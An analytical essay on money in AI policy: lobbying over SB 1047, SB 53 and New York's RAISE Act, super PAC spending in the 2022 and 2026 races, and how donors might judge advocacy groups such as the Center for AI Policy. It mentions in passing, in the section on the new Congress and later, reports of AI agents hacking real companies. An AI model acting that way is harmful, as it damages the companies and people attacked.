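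Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry bought influence over the Trump administration, starting with large gifts to the inauguration, and that the money produced clear "returns" in policy. The timing fits, but Trump had already promised during the 2024 campaign, before any inauguration gifts, to repeal Biden's AI order. Donors may have rewarded views he already held or also strengthened them, and the public record doesn't show which.

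About a week after the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it. The legislature had passed the bill, sponsored by Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, by large majorities in June. Encode and other safety groups supported it, while technology investors and trade groups opposed it. The agreed changes brought it close to SB 53, removed its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers.

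Hochul had good reasons to sign some version of the bill. California had already passed a law the companies could accept, most voters wanted regulation, and she was about to run for re-election in a state where Trump is unpopular. Industry lobbying probably helps explain the amendments. The safety groups can take some credit for the bill's existence and perhaps for the 72-hour rule.

### Did money decide these cases?

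The Counterfactual argues that industry has been winning because safety groups barely fight, citing SB 1047, the executive order and the GAIN AI Act. The table includes the cases that this argument does not cover.

| Proposal | Who had more money | Position of the governor or president | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opponents | Against | Newsom vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state laws | Supporters | For | The Senate removed it |
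| SB 53 | Opponents, though Anthropic supported it | For, after his experts' report | It became law |
| GAIN AI Act | Probably supporters | Against | Negotiators dropped it |
| RAISE Act | Opponents | For a weaker version | A weaker version became law |

The richer side got what it wanted on SB 1047 and part of what it wanted on the RAISE Act. The governor's or president's position matched the result in every case except the moratorium. The executive order barely counts as a lobbying defeat, since Trump needed no votes to issue it and had failed to get preemption through Congress.

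The five cases fit Baumgartner and colleagues' findings. Safety groups lost when they wanted new rules that the executive opposed, and won when they joined many allies in defending existing state powers. More lobbying money would probably not have saved SB 1047 or the GAIN AI Act unless it had changed Newsom's or Trump's mind. But five cases can't prove much, and a governor's position may reflect lobbying.

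Being heavily outspent is still a disadvantage. The richer side won six of the seven lopsided contests in which it was defending existing policy, and independent safety groups are usually the poorer side. If Kang's formula applied to AI, companies that outspent safety groups by 20 to one would have only about 2.4 times their effect when both sides wanted the same kind of outcome. The 24-fold advantage Kang found for opponents over supporters would matter far more.

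### What the new Congress may do

Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier AI before the midterms. In September lawmakers were more willing to regulate, but the process looked slow (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. By the end of that month, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the election was a measure on AI's electricity costs that News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) calls "relatively toothless".

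The new members want stronger regulation, but Trump can veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to expect lighter rules. Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override it. Even with the 56 Senate seats that Hashim thought possible, they would need 11 Republican votes there.

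Supporters of AI rules have a few ways round a Trump veto. They could attach the rules to the defence bill, so that he would have to veto all of it. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, for other reasons, and Congress overrode him. They could also offer him the preemption he wants. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from June that did this. Congressional committees can also hold hearings and demand documents without his signature.

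Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible, but expects different state laws to remain. Hashim is more optimistic and forecasts a frontier bill in early 2027. The 6 per cent success rate for changes that an administration opposed is a reason for caution about that forecast, though the figure comes from ordinary issues. Reports of AI agents hacking real companies have put much more pressure on legislators than most of those issues did. If a law passes, such incidents will be a strong alternative explanation for it, so lobbyists will find it hard to prove how much they contributed.

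### How large an effect to expect

Spending $1 million on lobbying for a new federal law that the president opposes probably raises its chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points. Kang's model of energy lobbying gives about 0.04 points. AI safety has fewer lobbyists than energy did, so an additional one may have more effect, but the president's opposition would still be the main obstacle.

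Blocking a federal proposal looks more promising. In Kang's model, spending $1 million against a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass lowers its chance of passing by almost one percentage point. The effect could be several points in a close contest like the one over the moratorium, provided larger allies are already on the same side.

State bills may offer the best return because a few small groups can supply a willing legislator with a proposal, expert witnesses and supporters. Spending $1 million might raise a bill's chance of passing by several percentage points. These are judgements based on California and New York, two states with Democratic legislatures where many AI companies and their staff are based. In both states, the governor and the companies had a large say in the law's strength after the legislature voted, so a donor who funds a state campaign should also keep money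 for those negotiations.

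## What election spending achieved, from 2022 to the 2026 midterms

Lobbying rarely saves a bill that a president or governor opposes, so some donors try to change who holds office. Donors close to AI safety first did this on a large scale in 2022, in one House primary. In 2026 they spent more than $40 million on races across the country.

### Carrick Flynn's primary in Oregon

In 2022, Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th District, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. He had co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and had written with Nick Bostrom about superintelligent AI. He had never held office and had moved back to Oregon only in 2020.

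Protect Our Future, Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC, spent $11.4 million supporting Flynn, the most any PAC had spent for a candidate in a House primary. Two other groups backed Flynn, and Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) linked both to Bankman-Fried. Justice Unites Us, a group set up to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent $846,000 on the race, and all its money came from Protect Our Future. House Majority PAC, which is close to Nancy Pelosi, had received $6 million from Bankman-Fried.

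Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19 per cent of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 38 per cent. Flynn's side spent about $14 million, or $1,217 per vote, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022). Salinas's side spent $101 per vote.

The money became the main story of the race. In April, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (2022) reported that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn. Six of his rivals issued a joint statement condemning House Majority PAC for taking sides. Justice Unites Us started spending late enough that it didn't have to name its donor until after the vote. It then named a healthcare group that had given it nothing, which it called a "typo" when a reporter asked.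 In the last days of the race, Protect Our Future spent $813,000 on an advertisement against Salinas, its first attack on any candidate.

Flynn's supporters disagreed about how much the money had hurt him. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the link to cryptocurrency did more damage than expected, but puts more weight on Flynn's lack of local experience. Bankman-Fried had given $1 million to $2 million each to several candidates with more experience. Their opponents also called them tools of the crypto industry, yet most had won or were likely to win.

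A local Democratic official replied that fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from the state. The official thought Flynn's out-of-state donors would have done more for pandemic prevention by using their money to interest Salinas in it. That was a guess, but a reasonable one, because Salinas was an experienced legislator and the likely winner.

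The advertising probably did win votes, since Flynn was almost unknown and finished second. But he needed about twice as many votes as he got to win, and the $14 million had already bought so much television time that his advertisements sometimes ran three times in an hour.

### The two networks of 2026

Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

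The network announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million, according to filings compiled by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Some of the difference may be money held by the network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

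Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, as a response to it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, run it. They want binding safety rules, supported by both parties, for the companies building the most advanced models.

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), $20 million in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It said that vast sums were going to groups that opposed AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. It wanted to support transparency rules for AI developers, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger ones.

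In July Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, this time calling for stronger rules than transparency alone. It barred the group from spending either gift on elections, but some coverage missed this. For example, the Bloomberg Government headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates.

The condition may still have helped the network's election work indirectly. A 501(c)(4) can't make election work its main activity, so every dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spent on policy gave it more room to spend other donors' money on elections. It also spared those donors from paying for the policy work themselves.

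In April, Anthropic also set up a separate PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. In November 2025 Leading the Future had promised to keep Alex Bores out of the House because he wrote the RAISE Act, and to oppose other politicians who did similar things. It spent about $8.1 million against him.

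Safety groups spent more than twice as much to support Bores. Published figures for the race differ because they cover different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million that the two networks spent for and against Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted other safety PACs, which brought spending for Bores to $19 million and the total to $27 million. Those PACs included You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds, and Dream NYC, whose donors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

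Bores came second of five candidates. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39 per cent of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had given $10 million to support him. No AI company spent heavily on Lasher, who told the companies on election night that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you".

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He went further than Bores on data centres and wanted a moratorium on building them. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores.

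Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, called this spin. He told Rogelberg that the safety side had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Bores and Lasher were similar, which limited what a win for Bores could have achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that the $19 million raised his chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that having him in the House instead of Lasher would have raised a good federal law's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The spending would then have raised the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. When the president opposes a law, $1 million of lobbying could be expected to achieve about that much at most.

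If the front-runner had opposed AI regulation, electing Bores might have raised the law's chance of passing by five percentage points, making the same spending ten times as valuable. On this reasoning, donors should look for close races in which the leading candidates disagree about AI. Funding a strong supporter of regulation can be a poor choice if the likely winner also supports it.

### The general election

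Both networks were more careful after June. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The table shows how the main groups did, using Gage's results.

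| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats it supported | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | All won |
| Public First, Republicans it supported | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer, Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, competitive races it chose | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all Republicans) | All lost |
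| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | Jon Husted, Flint, Jay Feely, Buckhout (Republicans), Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (all Republicans) | All lost |

Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina's Senate race, where Annie Andrews beat Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". But the network won in Florida's 25th District, where it supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Singer. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours the AI industry, spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates, in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

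Wiener may be the most useful winner for safety donors because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. But San Francisco would have elected a Democrat anyway, so Public First's money mattered only if it helped him beat other Democrats.

### How much the AI groups spent

News reports gave totals from $44 million to $79 million. They differ mainly because they cover different dates and different kinds of spending.

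| Total | Source | What it covers | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | CNBC (2026) | The two largest networks, on 40 House and Senate candidates | End of June |
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors only, including gifts to candidates | Mid-October |
| $72.3 million | Gage, using Transformer's tracker | Super PACs on both sides of the AI argument | 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, using White's tracker | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Early November |

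Of the $72.3 million, $44.4 million came from the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. Curi's figure is three weeks older and covers only safety donors, yet it is higher than $44.4 million, probably because it includes money that individuals gave directly to candidates.

The last two totals cover nearly the same period but differ by almost $7 million, probably because the trackers include different groups and payments. Estimates for the South Carolina race alone range from $3.2 million in Gage's count of official filings to $4.8 million in press reports. Super PAC totals also leave out most policy advertising by 501(c)(4)s, the kind of work Anthropic's gifts could fund.

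Safety groups outspent the industry in these elections by about 1.6 to one, although the industry spends far more on lobbying. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election, so the safety groups' advantage came partly from its decision not to spend that money.

### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate without affecting any election, by giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future imitated. An industry newsletter credited Fairshake with winning 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

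If a PAC backed 74 favourites who each had a 98 per cent chance of winning and 18 candidates in even races, about 89 per cent of its candidates would win on average, even if its money had no effect.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together won every race they entered, and they chose competitive races, so safe seats don't explain their record. But their 11 wins involve only ten candidates, because both groups opposed Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election that went badly for Republicans everywhere. If the nine races were independent and each Republican had an 80 per cent chance of losing without the groups' advertisements, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction. The swing can't explain the defeat of Gomez, the one Democrat, but a single race is little evidence that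 the advertisements worked.

Public First's results also follow the national swing closely. Its four Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost, which is roughly what would have happened if it had spent nothing. Some of these losses followed successful primary spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win his Republican primary in Alabama. He then lost in November, so the race counts as a failure in the November results, even though a donor who wanted a Republican nominee open to AI safeguards got one.

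Randomised experiments are better evidence than win rates. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact did change votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Early contact also had an effect, but it faded before election day.

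Most of those experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television, where super PACs spend much of their money. The results are more encouraging for donors in primaries, where Kalla and Broockman did find some persuasive effects. Primary voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*, a collection of forum comments, cites a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that early fundraising predicts who wins primaries much better than who wins general elections. However, strong candidates also raise early money more easily, so the money may not be why they win.

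If the experiments are a good guide, the networks were right to spend most of their money in primaries. But even in primaries, large sums can fail to beat a candidate with strong local support, as happened in the Flynn and Bores races.

### Does the money make candidates less afraid?

Election spending could also change how other politicians behave, even when the candidate it supports loses. Industry groups used this idea first. Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and after he lost, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that opposing cryptocurrency was a good way to end a career. Leading the Future hoped to make a similar example of Bores, so that any legislator thinking of writing an AI bill would expect millions of dollars in attack ads.

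Public First promised to protect legislators who backed AI safeguards. In June Carson said that no such official would "stand alone". By this argument, the $19 million spent supporting Bores was worthwhile even though he lost, because it showed other politicians that they would get help too.

Several events after the primary fit this account. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians no longer seemed to fear it afterward. Carson said he would welcome another fight in Colorado, where Rutinel was running. White's summary of that race lists money from Public First and You Can Push Back for Rutinel's side, but none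 from Leading the Future.

However, Calvin and Carson both work for the side that claims success, and Leading the Future had other reasons to retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in elections, told Sledge the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. Brown's return to the Senate in November, despite $64 million of crypto spending on the race, may also have made politicians less afraid of industry money, and AI safety donors had little to do with his win.

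Other politicians could draw the opposite lesson from the Bores race. He wrote an AI safety law, opponents spent $8 million attacking him, and he lost even though his allies spent more than twice that. Lasher, who only co-sponsored the law, faced no such campaign and won. A cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for an AI bill but dangerous to lead one. That would seriously hurt the safety movement, which needs legislators to write and negotiate bills.

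Politicians kept talking about AI in 2026. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). But public anger would have encouraged those advertisements even without Public First. Criticising data centres is also easier than sponsoring a law on catastrophic risk.

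Researchers could test the argument by counting how many AI safety bills each member of Congress sponsored or cosponsored in three periods: before Leading the Future threatened Bores in November 2025, between the threat and the June primary, and after the primary. If the threat frightened members, those in competitive seats should have cut back more than those in safe seats in the second period. If the spending for Bores reassured them, they should have caught up in the third. News such as the July hacking incidents would affect both groups, so comparing the groups would remove much of the news's influence. Confidential interviews with congressional staff could show whether members had discussed the super PACs when deciding what to sponsor.

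If deterrence works, a donor may be able to achieve it for less than Public First spent in New York. Several donors could pledge to defend any legislator whom industry groups attack for supporting an AI safety law, and pay only if an attack came. A pledge that deterred attacks would cost almost nothing, but the donors would have to keep enough money available to make it credible to Leading the Future, which has more than $20 million in hand and says it is preparing for 2028.

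## Can funders tell good advocacy from bad? The Center for AI Policy

A donor who accepts the general case for advocacy still has to choose which groups to fund. Donors who can't tell good lobbying groups from bad ones will fund some of each and achieve less than the general case would lead them to expect. Win rates are a misleading way to judge super PACs, and lobbying groups don't even have election results to judge them by.

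### Why results are a poor guide

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, explained why advocacy is hard to evaluate in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They compared the campaign for American health care reform, which led to the Affordable Care Act in 2010, with the campaign to cap greenhouse gas emissions, whose bill died at about the same time without reaching the Senate floor. Both campaigns had large budgets, broad alliances and more than a decade of preparation. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck.

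Advocacy is even harder to judge because its results can take years to appear. In 2010 Congress repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military, after years of quiet persuasion and lawsuits that would have looked fruitless for most of that time. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked before can stop working. Flooding Congress with phone calls once impressed legislators, but it lost its effect when every group started doing it. And when dozens of groups work on a law, each has good reason to claim credit for it.

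Suppose a group lobbies for twelve bills. If it is good, each bill has a 6 per cent chance of passing, and if it is useless, each has a 4 per cent chance. That gap is much larger than the effects Kang's study of energy lobbying found. A donor who initially thinks the group is equally likely to be good or useless, and then sees all twelve bills fail, should still put the chance that it is good at about 44 per cent. If one bill passes, the chance is still only about 54 per cent.

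In *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles compared lobbying to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a polluter as the target. The polluter mostly relies on the chamber being empty. Advocates need to be ready for the rare opportunity to succeed, but their skill has little to do with whether it comes. Teles said people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

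### Judging organisations or judging plans

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge an organisation over many years, not campaign by campaign. A good advocacy group notices when the politics change, works out what its opponents are doing and drops tactics that have stopped working. To find such groups, a funder needs staff who know the politics of the issue and have sources who trust them. People who work on an issue may be too harsh about rivals for the same grants or too kind about friends, but they usually know whom legislators take seriously. Teles and Schmitt also recommend funding many different groups and judging the whole set of grants together, since most of the grants will seem to have achieved nothing.

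Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, of the Walton Family Foundation, disagreed in the same journal. Their foundation agrees with each advocacy group in advance who will do what, by when, how much will change and what evidence will confirm it. In 2011 it paid the New Teacher Project, which wanted schools to distinguish good teachers from bad, to publish a report. The plan was to measure press coverage and then downloads. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, also cited the report in public.

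This method establishes whether a group did what it promised. But downloads measure attention, and Duncan's citation doesn't show whether the report changed his mind or supported a view he already held. Professional evaluators who commented on the original article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review described a better use of plans. They help advocates write down how they expect change to happen, then check later which assumption was wrong. Donors can learn from this even when the bill fails.

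### What the Center for AI Policy did

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, named Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director. Its first funding came from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. In June 2023 the group had four volunteers, none with political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including former aides to members of both parties.

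The Center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced models and created a small government office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate. It also covered legal liability, emergency powers and the tracking of large chip purchases. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans. The group didn't ask for a pause in AI development, because congressional aides met that idea with "blank stares".

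In May 2025 Green-Lowe, by then the executive director, published an appeal for money that listed what the group had done in just under two years:

- 406 meetings with congressional offices
- 20 events, and 46 mentions in outlets such as Politico and Fox News
- public endorsements of about a dozen bills, three of whose sponsors quoted the group in press releases
- three sets of edits that congressional offices accepted into draft bills
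- 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills

He later put the cost to donors at about $2 million. That is roughly $4,900 a meeting if nothing else on the list had any value.

The edits are the most impressive item and the hardest to check. Green-Lowe said they would have strengthened a safety office's powers or protected its officials' financial independence, but he wouldn't name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette. None of the edited bills passed, though that Congress passed very little. The group was also the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It may have spotted something other groups missed, or they may have thought the bill wouldn't pass.

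In a September 2025 post-mortem, a former employee wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had made a difference.

### How the money ran out

In 2024 several donors wrote the group six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours and raising a year's salary for that person took about one hour, and he hired on that basis. In 2025 the group's income fell by more than half.

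By May the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 in reserve and costs of $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink the organization. Two lobbyists were already covering 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and congressional offices had asked awkward questions when nobody on staff could explain which voters the group represented. *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, also sought money mainly for salaries. One private donor gave $10,000, but the appeals didn't raise enough.

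The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for its volunteer network. Restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months. The six-month total, about $900,000, is less than a third of what Coefficient Giving granted Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

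### Why the funders said no

The large funders did not publish their reasons. Most of what outsiders know comes from private emails that Green-Lowe posted afterwards.

Coefficient told him that it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because such work is sensitive and few donors are willing to pay for it. It praised the group's policy drafting, which an ordinary charity could do, but doubted its "political aptitudes". It considered the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. Longview wrote that the group was doing good work, but that Longview's donors had more promising options than they could fund. Tallinn's fund, which had supported the group earlier, passed on anonymous comments from its evaluators, one of whom admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

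The former employee had assumed that funders disliked advocacy, but changed his mind after people who knew the funders told him that the group's own mistakes were to blame, above all hiring too quickly. Some staff were in the wrong jobs, the group lacked technical expertise, and disagreements over strategy were part of the reason two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups had not publicly run short of money, which also suggests that the problem was partly specific to this group.

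He still thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high. They worried that a clumsy group would use up officials' patience with the whole field, make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law. He accepted that these risks were real but pointed out that nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good. He also blamed a bias towards research, and guessed that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million a year that he thought went to AI safety, though he considered any share from 1 to 15 per cent plausible.

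Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal suspected another cause, the departure in spring 2024 of Larsen, whom donors had known and trusted. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, doubted that the group could become powerful enough before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had given his departure far too much weight, though no funder has confirmed that. A founder's loss of confidence is evidence about an organisation, but Larsen's doubts were mostly about Congress and his own fit for the job, and would have applied to any group with the same aim.

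### What eight refusals are worth

Another commenter argued that a group turned down by every major funder is probably worse than it looks to a small donor, because funders hear private criticism and have little reason to repeat it in public. If the only obstacle had been the awkwardness of funding politics, the commenter added, the funders could have quietly recommended the group to less constrained donors.

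Green-Lowe listed eight donors who had declined to fund the group, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Alexander and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant fund run largely by part-time managers. Their refusals are stronger evidence against the group if they decided independently. Suppose that a funder turns down 60 per cent of good advocacy groups and 90 per cent of bad ones, and that a donor initially thinks the group is equally likely to be good or bad. Eight independent refusals would cut the chance that the group is good to about 4 per cent. If all eight funders relied on the same few people in Washington, their refusals would count as one, and the chance would be 40 per cent.

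The truth probably lies between those figures. One of the evaluators for Tallinn's fund said he was deferring to others, and some donors told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the group wasn't a good opportunity. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he didn't know enough about the group to have a strong view. A small donor could therefore learn more by asking two of the funders who had advised them than by counting how many funders refused.

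### Written criteria and political experience

Green-Lowe thinks the funders lacked the people and the methods to judge a group like his. He used LinkedIn and the websites of five funders to look up the staff who evaluate their AI safety grants. He found one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 per cent of one, he got five experts and 19 researchers, or nearly four researchers per expert. He chose the weights himself, and he had just lost his funding, but even a much more generous count would leave the researchers in a clear majority.

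He also found that almost none of these people had worked as grantmakers outside the effective altruism movement, the community of donors and researchers from which much AI safety funding grew. He wanted funders to recruit experienced advocates and experienced grantmakers, and to publish scoring rules. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where an applicant could earn up to 8 points for providing the homes it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Under his proposal, evaluators could override a score but would have to explain why in writing.

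Grantmakers gave him several answers. One feared that advocates would try to inflate their scores, for example by booking hundreds of meetings with junior aides. Green-Lowe replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too, and that nobody objects to food inspectors' checklists just because restaurants might sweep their floors to pass. Another grantmaker had once suggested rating projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders had to rely on their best judgement. Green-Lowe thought that funders who couldn't estimate a grant's value to the nearest factor of ten shouldn't be choosing between individual grants.

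The comparison with restaurants and homeless shelters is weak, because a clean kitchen makes food safer and a bed houses someone that night, while a well-run meeting with an aide may lead to nothing for ten years. Mainstream philanthropy hasn't settled how to score advocacy either, as Teles and Schmitt's dispute with the Walton staff shows. Green-Lowe has a stronger point about hiring, because Teles and Schmitt put more weight on the evaluator's experience than on any method.

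Funders could easily adopt one part of his proposal, which is to write down predictions before they decide on a grant. Longview says it already gives donors quantitative predictions for the grants it recommends. If funders also made predictions about the groups they reject, they could check how good their judgement is. In spring 2025, a funder could have estimated the chance that Congress would seriously consider compulsory outside audits of AI models by the end of 2026. Many people would have said it was low, but the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 included such audits. The Center may have had nothing to do with that, since others had also proposed audits, but someone could ask the two offices where the idea came from.

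Hiring will take time. Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the job also involves finding founders and designing new grants, which a scoring sheet for applications wouldn't help with. BlueDot Impact has been developing a course for new grantmakers, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* by Kim (2026), who is working on the course. It can teach someone to assess a budget, but it can't give them ten years of contacts in Congress.

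### Four things a donor could measure

Suppose a lobbying group spends $1.6 million a year, the Center's minimum budget, mostly on a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. At the end of the year, the donor asks the group to report four measures. The table assigns the whole budget to each measure when calculating its cost.

| Measure | Result | Cost per unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
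| Meetings with congressional offices | 200 | $8,000 | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Edits accepted into bills | 3 | $533,000 | Whether the bill will pass, and whether the edit improves it |
| Extra sponsors for the bill | 4 | $400,000 | Whether sponsors will do more than sign |
| Lawmakers who would not have acted otherwise | 2 | $800,000 | Influence that appears only years later |

Meetings are the easiest to count and to inflate. The health policy article *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) calls such counts "necessary, but not sufficient". The donor should also ask how senior the aides were and how often an office got in touch first. Green-Lowe said senior staff regularly asked his group for advice, which is better evidence than the count of 406 meetings.

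To check the edits, the donor can compare the drafts from before and after the group's suggestion. If the group can't share them, the donor could ask for a confidential call with the aide who accepted the change and find out whether anyone else had suggested it.

To estimate how many sponsors a group won for a bill, a funder needs to compare the offices it visited with similar offices it didn't. Suppose the group visited 40 offices and ten of them then sponsored the bill, compared with six of 40 similar offices it didn't visit. The group can claim about four extra sponsors, not ten. Even four is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the visits had no effect. If the group chose the friendliest offices to visit, the comparison also overstates its effect. The group could avoid that by listing 80 offices and picking at random which 40 to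 visit first.

The last measure is closest to what the donor is paying for, but it also relies most on judgement. An interviewer whom aides trust would ask why the lawmaker signed, who raised the issue first and what would have happened without the group. Aides may forget, or answer out of politeness. The Center's own best example is ambiguous. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom it had endorsed, sent AI companies a letter that echoed wording from its candidate questionnaire, but he had already pledged to promote AI safety and might have written a similar letter anyway.

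The Center said its main purpose was to have a tested bill and trusted contacts ready when a disaster made Congress want to act, and none of the four figures measures that. A donor could check part of this by asking committee staff whom they would call first after a serious AI incident, without mentioning the Center. If no one named it after three years, that would be a good reason to stop funding it.

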